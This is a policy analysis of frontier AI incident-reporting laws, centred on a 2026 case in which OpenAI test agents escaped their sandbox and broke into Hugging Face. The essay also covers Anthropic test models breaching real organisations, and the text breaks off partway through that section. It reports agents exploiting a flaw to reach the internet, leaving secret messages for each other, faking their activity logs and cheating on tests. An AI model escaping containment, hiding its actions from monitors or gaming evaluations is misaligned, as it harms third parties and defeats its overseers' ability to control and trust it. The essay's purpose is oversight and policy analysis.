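# Forum shopping and narrow definitions in frontier AI incident reporting

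## Who must report AI incidents, and how a developer could report less

An AI incident report is a company's notice to a public authority that one of its AI models has caused serious harm, or has behaved in a way that makes serious harm more likely. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, meaning models that serve many different tasks, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since adopted their own. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026.

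All three state laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as "large" and has extra duties. Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", which are roughly events where a model helps cause a death, an injury or a catastrophe, or deceives its own developer in circumstances that raise the risk of catastrophe.

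Under these laws, a company's own staff initially decide whether an event fits the definition, what day they discovered it, which authority to notify where the law allows a choice, and how much to write down. A company that would rather not report can make each decision in its own favour, and the wording of the statutes determines how far it can legally do this.

### What a report is for

A developer knows far more about its models than any government does. It holds the records of what a model did during a task, sees test results that it need not publish, and may use a model internally before anyone outside has heard of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of California's governor, described "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It argued for incident reporting on the grounds that even well-designed safety policies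 don't prevent every bad outcome, so public authorities need some way to learn about harms once a model is in use.

The California legislature adopted that reasoning in the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Lawmakers wrote that authorities must be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and that some developers were not voluntarily disclosing enough. California's reporting form must also cover whether the incident arose from internal use of the model, the kind of incident outsiders are least likely to notice.

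Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to healthcare, and break the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

- what the system is for
- who reports, and to whom
- whether it covers safety, security or rights
- whether it waits for harm or also takes in near misses and hazards
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who learns the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with the report afterwards

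The first choice is the reporting system's purpose, which shapes most of the other choices. A system can aim at learning, so that an industry does not repeat its accidents, or at accountability, so that someone answers for them. Wei and Heim find that few systems manage both, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer information. Aviation solved this by separating learning from enforcement. American aviation staff send voluntary safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can offer anonymity and some protection from liability. NASA has received more than two million of these reports since 1975. The railroad regulator copied the scheme but persuaded only 23 of about 800 companies to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical data, would be more forthcoming than the railroads.

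The state AI laws mostly aim at accountability. They make reporting compulsory, and a developer that fails to report can be fined. They differ in how directly reports reach the official who can sue. In California, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. New York's receiving office must consider passing reports on to the Attorney General. Illinois developers must send theirs directly to the Attorney General. If the aviation experience carries over to AI, Illinois will get the most guarded reports of the three, though this is a guess based on another industry.

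The state laws differ from the safety literature on near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so most of the lessons are in events where nobody was hurt. Most such events are not reportable under the state definitions, where deception of the developer is the only category that does not depend on harm.

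### The four regimes

The table's state entries are based on the AGORA copy of SB 53; New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which is the RAISE Act's final amendment as introduced; and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems (Article 73) and for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55). The table lists the Article 55 duty, because it is the one that concerns frontier developers, and the fines in Article 101.

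| Law | Who reports | To whom | Headline deadline | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Cal OES | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
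| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Enacted July 2026; the incident section has no start date of its own |
| AI Act (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

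The bill that the Illinois legislature passed sets a start date of 1 January 2028 for the published safety framework and the annual outside audit, but not for incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), reads as though every duty, including incident reporting, begins on that date. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement the first of its kind in the country. A separate registration duty begins a year before the audit requirement.

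All three states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers. For example, a company that trains a model above the computing threshold and earns $400 million a year must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days, but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't.

The fines are also much smaller than those legislators first proposed. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a 72-hour reporting window and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The RAISE Act, before its amendment, allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Lawmakers also publicly weakened SB 53 before any developer had an incident to classify. Their amendments cut the maximum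 penalty from $10 million and limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

### Five ways to report less

In law, "forum shopping" means filing a case in whichever court is most likely to favour the litigant. In incident reporting, it means choosing the least demanding of several authorities or legal routes open for the same event. People sometimes use the phrase for any reluctance to report, which obscures the difference between legal and illegal ways of reporting less.

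Choosing the lighter route is forum shopping in the strict sense, and it is lawful wherever the statute offers the choice. That choice is limited because each state act makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws, so reporting to California does not satisfy New York's requirement. The main opening is deemed compliance, which lets a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's once the state has designated that rule as equivalent. A smaller opening is that, when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an "appropriate" authority within 24 hours but can pick which one. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reads New York's law as still requiring the ordinary report within 72 hours, so this second opening does little to reduce reporting there.

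A developer can also read the definition narrowly. This is lawful if the reading is correct, but if it is wrong, the developer has failed to report, and good faith is not a formal defence. SB 53 excuses good-faith errors in statements about risk but has no matching exception for missed reports. Companies in other industries have taken the same risk. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that told the federal safety regulator a fault was not safety-related, one of which later recalled vehicles for that fault. They also cite Kesari's research on state data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies relied on the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. After states closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

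A developer can delay its report by dating the discovery late, because the 15-day reporting period starts with discovery, which happens inside the company, and SB 53 does not define "discovering". A developer that spends two weeks establishing whether its model caused an injury is probably within the law. But if a developer's engineers knew on Monday and its filing gives Friday of the following week as the date of discovery, it has misstated a fact. It has also missed the deadline if it reported more than 15 days after the true date.

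Not investigating at all is the hardest of the five to police. A company is unlikely to discover an incident it doesn't look into, and none of the three state laws contains a separate duty to investigate a suspicious event. It therefore seems lawful for a smaller frontier developer not to investigate. A large one must publish and follow a framework describing how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so neglect is a violation if the developer committed to more in its framework, though a vague framework commits it to little. Wei and Heim note a related habit in cybersecurity, where firms that expect a lawsuit keep fewer records of what went wrong, which leaves less to report.

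Last, a developer can file on time but put very little in the report. California's form has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. A few sentences could satisfy that, and a report that short is lawful as long as it does not materially mislead about catastrophic risk. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to. New York's office can require more by regulation, including information from after the incident.

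### What silence costs

Suppose a large developer cares only about money. Reporting costs it an amount C, which includes legal fees, staff time, awkward questions from officials, perhaps a delayed product. Staying silent exposes it to a penalty F, but only if someone finds out (probability p) and a court then holds that the event was reportable (probability q). The developer stays silent when

C > p × q × F

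Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives California's maximum for the penalty F as $1 million per violation. The other numbers here are illustrative. If the chance of discovery is 30% and the chance that a court finds the event reportable is 50%, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $150,000. By this calculation, a report that would cost the company more than $150,000 is not worth filing.

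The result does not depend much on the guessed probabilities. Even if both were 100%, a developer that stayed silent would pay at most $1 million for a single violation. A company at the bottom of the "large" bracket takes in about $1.4 million a day, so if an honest report would delay a product by a day and cost that day's revenue, the report would cost more than the fine. In practice, F would often be below the maximum, because the court must scale the penalty to the severity of the violation.

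Under the formula, vague drafting also weakens the incentive to report borderline events. An event squarely inside the definition has a q near one, while an event at the edge might have a q of 0.2 and so a lower expected penalty. The incentive to stay silent is therefore strongest in the cases where an official's judgement would be most useful. An event plainly outside the definition has a q of zero, and a developer that doesn't report it isn't evading a reporting duty.

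Real companies do not weigh fines alone, and several things push the other way.

Employees who report violations raise p. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report a violation to the Attorney General, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, and lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins a retaliation case. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, while everyone else must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar provisions, but New York's amendment has no whistleblower section.

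Victims also raise p, and a developer has less control over them than over its own staff. If a model breaks into a company's systems, that company has its own logs and its own reasons to publish. Members of the public may also report an incident directly, as the codified section on Counsel Stack confirms, but Cal OES is only required to review reports from developers.

If exposure would also cost the company R in lost customers and trust, the right-hand side of the formula becomes p × (q × F + R). R does not depend on q because newspapers and customers can react before a court decides whether the incident met the definition. For a developer that sells to banks or governments, R could easily be much larger than a $1 million fine, and this is probably the best reason to expect honest reporting from the largest firms. But reputation encourages reporting only when p is well above zero. An incident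 that stays inside the company, with no victim and no witness inclined to talk, poses almost no risk to its reputation.

Liability for false statements also discourages underreporting. Saying nothing does not trigger it, but a large developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer concealing an incident would have to avoid revealing it in those documents, and a materially misleading document is a separate violation with its own penalty of up to $1 million.

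Together, these pressures make outright concealment less attractive than the inequality alone suggests, and they make the thin report seem the most attractive of the five. A thin report avoids the penalty for failing to report and protects the company if the incident becomes public. It also keeps C low, because California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Nobody has yet published data that would test this.

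### What would count as evidence

When a developer does not report an event that alarmed people, it may have avoided a duty to report, or the legislature may never have imposed one. The second explanation should be ruled out first by comparing the known facts with the statute's definition. If nobody died or was injured, no catastrophic risk came to pass, and the model did not deceive its developer in the way the statute describes, then the event went unreported because the statute did not require a report.

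When an event falls inside the definition or near its edge, some findings would suggest avoidance. The most persuasive would be that a company called the event severe to one authority, or in its own published account, but minor to another authority that imposes heavier duties. Internal messages showing that staff treated an incident as reportable before anyone changed its classification would be nearly as strong, as would server logs that date the discovery earlier than the filing does. Across many events, one could look for reports bunching in the lightest category, or for companies that declare for a federal route shortly before a damaging report is due. Changes in the law can also provide evidence. Kesari's result is persuasive because complaints fell in the states where the exemption disappeared. A developer's report of an event it had no duty to report can be evidence against avoidance.

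Incident reports are confidential, so the lack of a public report does not show that a developer failed to file one. California must produce annual summaries from January 2027 and New York from January 2028, while Illinois must produce its first by January 2029. The summaries will give anonymised, aggregated information, so outsiders will not be able to use them to check how a particular company classified a particular event.

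## The Hugging Face breach and California's definition of a critical safety incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The breach was the first prominent test of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and California officials concluded that it fell outside that definition.

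### The breach

OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a "sandbox", a closed computing environment meant to have no access to the open internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems using stolen credentials and other means. OpenAI said they did this because they had inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

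Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, describing more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. In late August two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation they had carried out with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

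Nobody is known to have been physically hurt. When OpenAI came forward, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

### Three categories that require harm

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The table lists them, paraphrased from the act and the California State Assembly committee analysis, and compares each with the breach.

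| Category | What must have happened | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised model weights | Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and a person dies or is injured | No injury |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm | Far below the scale required |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured | Control arguably lost, but no injury |
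| Deception of the developer | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so all three states exclude the same incidents. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, published their analysis, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, in July, within days of OpenAI's announcement.

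Most people would describe the breach as a loss of control, because OpenAI put its models in a closed environment and they left it and attacked a third party. California's loss-of-control category does not apply, however, because it also requires a death or bodily injury. Without that requirement, OpenAI would have had a hard time arguing that the breach was not reportable.

The Hugging Face breach was too small to fall under the catastrophe category. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

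The Hugging Face breach was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the models had arguably evaded their developer's control. The conduct therefore fits the act's definition, and only the scale of the harm falls short, though by a very wide margin. If the cleanup had cost Hugging Face $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the damage would have been 1% of the $1 billion threshold. A fall in the value of anyone's shares would not have counted, because the act excludes lost equity value from property damage.

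### The deception category

The one category with no harm requirement covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert that developer's "controls or monitoring". The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might have met one or more of these conditions but found it much less clear that it met them all.

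They thought the events could be read as deception, because the models had gotten past their restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information, or as the models simply using every means available to solve the task. Which reading is right depends partly on whether the models tried to hide what they were doing, which the public did not know in July.

Later investigations partly settled whether the agents had used deception. OpenAI's report described agents exploiting a software flaw to get internet access they were not supposed to have. That establishes that they got past a control, but not that they deceived anyone. METR's report, as summarised by Mission Local, described agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are difficult to explain as mere persistence, because developers use activity logs to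 find out what a model did, and a false entry misleads whoever reads it.

OpenAI still has a possible defence. The statute requires deception aimed at subverting the developer's controls or monitoring, so it matters which logs the agents falsified and who relied on them. If OpenAI's monitoring staff or software read those logs, the condition is very probably met. If the agents falsified a record that mattered only for scoring the test, OpenAI could call it cheating on an exam, which is bad behaviour but perhaps not what the legislature meant. The secret messages raise a similar question, since agents can use an unapproved channel without intending to hide it from their developer. The safety filters are irrelevant here because OpenAI turned them off itself, so the models had no need to subvert them. Even so, the evidence of deception is much stronger than it was when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

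Sources interpret the evaluation condition differently. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as those that happen outside an evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI's test, based on a benchmark called ExploitGym, aimed to elicit hacking ability on a specific task in a controlled environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company.

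Their narrower reading of the exclusion fits the text better. The legislature excluded evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls, when it could have excluded all evaluations. There is a decent argument that a hacking test with the safeguards off invites a model to exploit any flaw it finds, including flaws in its own sandbox, but that argument covers the escape and not the faked logs. The broad reading would also, oddly, exempt almost everything a model did in an evaluation from reporting under this category, even though developers run their most capable unreleased models in evaluations, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

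The catastrophic-risk condition is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that autonomous hacking ability raises the potential consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI models. If that were enough, nearly any deception by a more capable model would qualify. They considered an incident with limited financial harm and no physical injury to be far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute.

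The opposing case has since become stronger. The statute lists cyberattacks without human oversight as catastrophic conduct. The METR findings also suggest something more worrying than one clever model, since hundreds of agents took part in the same attack and some of the activity was concealed. Someone who had thought such coordination unlikely would have reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

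The statute sets no baseline for "materially increased." The comparison could be with what the developer believed the day before, with the previous model, or with a world without such a model. Under the first, the breach has a good chance of qualifying. Under the second, to argue that the breach does not qualify, OpenAI would need to show that the earlier model could have done much the same. A court would have to choose a baseline, and none has yet done so.

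Because all three conditions must hold at once, doubts about each one add up. The cost comparison in the previous section used q for the probability that a court would find an event reportable. Suppose that in July a lawyer put the chance of proving deception at 50%, the chance that the evaluation exclusion did not apply at 80%, and the chance of proving increased catastrophic risk at 30%. These numbers are invented, and treating them as independent is a simplification, but they give

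q = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12

If the METR findings raise the first figure to 90%, q becomes about 0.22. If they also raise the last figure to 50%, because coordinated concealment is itself evidence of danger, q becomes 0.36. With the breach already public and a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty for not reporting would have risen from $120,000 to $360,000. The evidence matters a good deal, but a company could still reasonably think it would win.

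Arnold and Llerena's deeper objection to this category is that often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event reveals a greater danger, until someone has investigated. An incident report is supposed to start that investigation, but under SB 53 the developer needs the results first to know whether it has to report.

### What California's officials concluded

At a state hearing on privacy and consumer protection on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the agency later told the outlet that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

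The spokesperson has a point, since companies suffer routine intrusions all the time and an emergency agency has little use for a report on each one. But in this case the company's own models carried out the intrusion, against a third party and contrary to the company's intentions. A legislature could easily write a definition that distinguishes such an incident from a routine intrusion.

Snow also spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood published, so he could not have taken their public findings on concealment into account. His use of the word "threshold" suggests that he was thinking mainly about the harm categories, since the deception category has no casualty count or damage figure. Cal OES gave its statement to Mission Local some time before the article appeared on 9 September, and nothing in the statement suggests that the agency had reconsidered the deception category in light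 of the new evidence.

Snow's remark also does not bind the courts or the Attorney General, the only official who can seek a penalty. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack and that the state has since sued OpenAI over it.

The rest of the state government has nonetheless acted as though Snow was right. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law. One change would update the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). This suggests that the governor's office did not think the definition already covered the breach.

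It is unclear whether OpenAI filed anything with Cal OES. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated about the incident with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not include Cal OES. OpenAI may have sent a report even if, as Snow believes, none was due. No SB 53 incident report from any developer appears to have become public.

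Legislators seem not to know either. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the legislature passed it. Given her remarks, it would be hard to tell from an absence of reports to Cal OES whether developers were hiding incidents or the law required so little that they had nothing to report.

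The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had raised this problem the year before in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objecting that the act contains no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In the Hugging Face case, the first public notice came from the victim, a source the group had not listed.

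Even if OpenAI sent no report, it can't be accused of shopping for a lenient interpretation to protect itself, because Cal OES, which receives the reports, has publicly read the definition the same way. OpenAI could have decided not to report to Cal OES without misdating anything, stretching a word or choosing a lighter reporting route. Evidence from inside the company could still change this assessment, such as messages from July showing that staff who knew about the faked logs treated the event as reportable and were overruled. No such evidence has come out.

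A dispute from February 2026 is a closer example of a developer reading a rule narrowly. OpenAI had treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cybersecurity capability, which calls for extra safeguards under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and so had broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards to apply only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. OpenAI may have been right about what it had meant, but it was interpreting its own rule, and its interpretation allowed the release. In the Hugging Face case, the legislature wrote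 the rule and a state agency interpreted it.

### What a report would have told the state

If OpenAI had decided to report, it could probably have satisfied California's short form by writing that during an internal evaluation its models had obtained unauthorised internet access and entered another company's systems, that it was investigating, and that the models were in internal use.

Drawing in part on questions from the AI researcher Stephen Casper, Arnold and Llerena list information that an official would want but the form does not require. This includes how difficult the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives OpenAI had given the models, and how far their safeguards differed from those on the publicly available versions. It also includes whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, how long it took to notice the incident, and how quickly it warned the affected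 companies.

The requirement to explain why an event qualifies also discourages developers from reporting when they are unsure whether they have to. To report the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have had to tell the state that its models had deceived it in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe, because deception is the only one of the four categories available. A company in doubt would be reluctant to sign that statement, even in confidence. The act encourages voluntary reports about models below the frontier threshold, but it has no matching provision for near misses involving frontier models, where voluntary reports would be more useful.

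OpenAI voluntarily told the public more than Cal OES would have learned from a minimal report, and the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, added further detail. But OpenAI confined their investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, Mission Local reported. The investigators could describe the agents' behavior in detail, but at OpenAI's request they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The reporting deadline also depends on when OpenAI should count as having discovered the breach.

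Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but according to the text on Counsel Stack, Cal OES and the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Confidentiality is stricter for reports on internal use of models, which Cal OES may show only to staff with a specific need to see them.

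The state might also have heard about the breach through those reports on internal use, which summarise a large developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk. They are due every three months unless the developer notifies the agency in writing of another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. If OpenAI assessed what the breach implied about its unreleased model, it could owe the state a summary of that assessment even though it owed no incident report. This depends on whether running a test counts as "internal use", and on whether OpenAI made an assessment at all. Arnold and Llerena warn about this kind of design, because a company has a reason to assess a risk poorly or not at all if its duty to report begins only after an assessment and nothing sets a minimum standard for that assessment.

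From January 2027, Cal OES will send the legislature and the governor anonymised annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first summary may not show whether OpenAI filed a report. A count of zero could mean that OpenAI filed nothing or that the agency decided the company's report did not describe a critical safety incident, and a count of one could refer to a different event.

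### Proposals to widen the definition

Arnold and Llerena propose replacing the present test with one based on what the government would learn from a report. They suggest that information could qualify if it is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking, or demonstrates a failure of safety or security. Deception and loss of control would still be enough to trigger a report but would no longer be necessary.

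The Hugging Face breach would meet every criterion, because OpenAI did not expect it, the agents found and used a previously unknown software flaw, and the sandbox failed. In the earlier calculation, q would rise from well below a half to nearly one, so a company that didn't report such a breach could no longer expect to win in court.

A trigger this wide would also cover many other events. Arnold and Llerena mention an earlier METR finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. One model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. Such behaviour might have been unexpected the first time, but if developers had to report every episode, Cal OES would receive a great many reports about behaviour it already understood. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting an agency refine the categories by regulation, so that it can drop a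 type of event once people understand it and add new types as they appear. They would also keep reports brief for the wide category and reserve detailed ones for a narrower set of serious events.

Rulemaking power would be a real change in California, because Cal OES can designate equivalent federal rules but cannot rewrite the definition of an incident. The act relies instead on annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, a duty that the office of the Governor of California (2025) highlighted when it announced the signing. A recommendation still needs a bill and a vote, which is slow compared with how quickly the models change. However, defining its own reporting categories is a broad power to give an agency that could not tell legislators in August whether the existing law was working, and Arnold and Llerena ask for that power to be narrow.

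In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an act it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This is modest evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to keep the definition narrow. The evidence is modest because OpenAI risked little by asking. The breach was already public, tougher rules looked likely whatever OpenAI did, and an amended law would bind its competitors too. A stronger act would have covered this breach only if it removed the harm requirements or the deception category's condition about catastrophic risk. Extra audits or larger fines would have made no difference, because the reporting duty did not apply.

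Newsom's September order took the direct approach of adding loss-of-control incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the aim as covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hackings. This would plainly be meant to include the Hugging Face breach, but the wording may not cover it. Arnold and Llerena think "loss of control" is hard to define and arguably does not describe this breach. A developer could say that its staff could have shut the models down at any moment and so never lost control of them. If the legislature uses the phrase without defining it, it will replace one excuse for not reporting with another.

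A more mechanical test would leave less to argue about. The law could require a report whenever a developer's model enters a computer system without the owner's permission, even if no one is harmed. Staff could usually tell from their records within days whether this had happened, and nobody would have to decide what the model intended. This rule would cover the Hugging Face breach but not the faked screenshot. However, it would miss dangerous behaviour that never leaves the developer's own network, so it could only supplement the deception category.

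On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a long guide to implementing SB 53 by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others. The guide presents the act as a way to generate evidence in a field where policymakers risk acting too early or too late. In its account, the law trusts companies to manage risks and disclose what they find because they hold most of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* advises California to ensure that the government receives sufficient information about serious incidents, and treats how officials sort incoming information as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. The advice may well reach the people who make those choices, since one of the writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES.

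In the Hugging Face breach, better sorting and fuller reports would have helped only after a report had arrived, and under Cal OES's reading, none was due. Cal OES can improve its form and procedures, but the gap that this breach exposed is in the statute. Carnegie describes the act as a first step that should not be the last.

Four experts convened by Governor Newsom to advise the state reported on 18 November. They included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), their recommendations include expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The recommendations would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days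 to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

The wider scope matters most for this breach, because a 48-hour deadline has no effect on an event that is not reportable. The deadline may also work poorly with a wide definition. Arnold and Llerena would allow relaxed timelines for many incidents, including ones like this, so that a company can concentrate on containing the problem. Where officials need to know quickly, they suggest a simple notice first and a full account later. The whistleblower proposal could matter more than it seems to, because former employees and contractors may be the most willing to reveal that a company's staff had doubts about a classification.

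State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said more cautiously that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to take further measures against loss of control. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

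As of early December 2026, California had not updated its definition of a critical safety incident. The two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, and every bill still pending died with it, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, but after that day's organising session they were not due back until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra was due to take office.

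Newsom announced on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November recommendations, but he did not name them. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) identified two relevant proposals, one from Senator Josh Becker on the pace of AI development and one from Senator Jerry McNerney on safety standards and evaluations. Neither description mentions the definition of a critical safety incident. Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting", and a law passed in a special session could take effect immediately. For now, California's definition remains as it was in July. New York's law, which uses the same wording, takes effect on 1 January.

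## Other intrusions by AI agents in 2026 and how they became known

Within three weeks of Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all said that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. At least two of them found out because another company had reported an intrusion first. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November. Anthropic began checking its test records two days after OpenAI's announcement. More cases became public in September, some through outsiders.

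No report filed under an AI law about any of these later cases has become public. Mission Local concluded that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases or the German website described below. The cases are therefore better evidence of how developers act when they have no legal duty to report than of whether they comply with such a duty.

### Six cases and their dates

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models "gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three different organizations". Each model was playing "capture the flag", a hacking exercise in which the player must find a secret hidden on a target machine. An error had left the models with access to the open internet, and they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions, according to Reuters'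 *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Two of the three victims had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* gives the dates of the review and of the notices to the victims.

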